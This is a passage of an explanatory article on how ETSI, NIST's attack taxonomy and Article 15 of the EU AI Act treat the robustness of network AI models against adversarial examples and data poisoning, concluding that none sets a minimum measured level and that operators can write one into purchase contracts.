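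ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has adopted O-RAN specifications and published baseline security requirements for AI systems. Under these requirements, developers must test a system's security before release, but there is no minimum score against adversarial examples. RCR Wireless also points operators to the GSMA's FS.31 guidance, which it describes as practical advice on matters such as protecting training data.

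NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, defines types of attack and describes ways to reduce the risk, along with their limits. Its use is voluntary, and it contains no pass mark.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical level for robustness. Where appropriate, the systems must include measures against adversarial examples and data poisoning. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this.

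Article 15 may not apply to many network models. The high-risk category includes safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, which would exclude most intrusion detectors. A model that prevents dangerous pressure in a water network is more likely to qualify.

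The Act, as passed in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the critical-infrastructure category. The date that binds operators therefore depends on the amended text.

None of these documents sets a minimum measured level of robustness for network models. An operator who wants one has to write it into the purchase contract. The contract could, for example, set a maximum evasion rate at a fixed false-alarm rate and define the attacker's access and perturbation budget.
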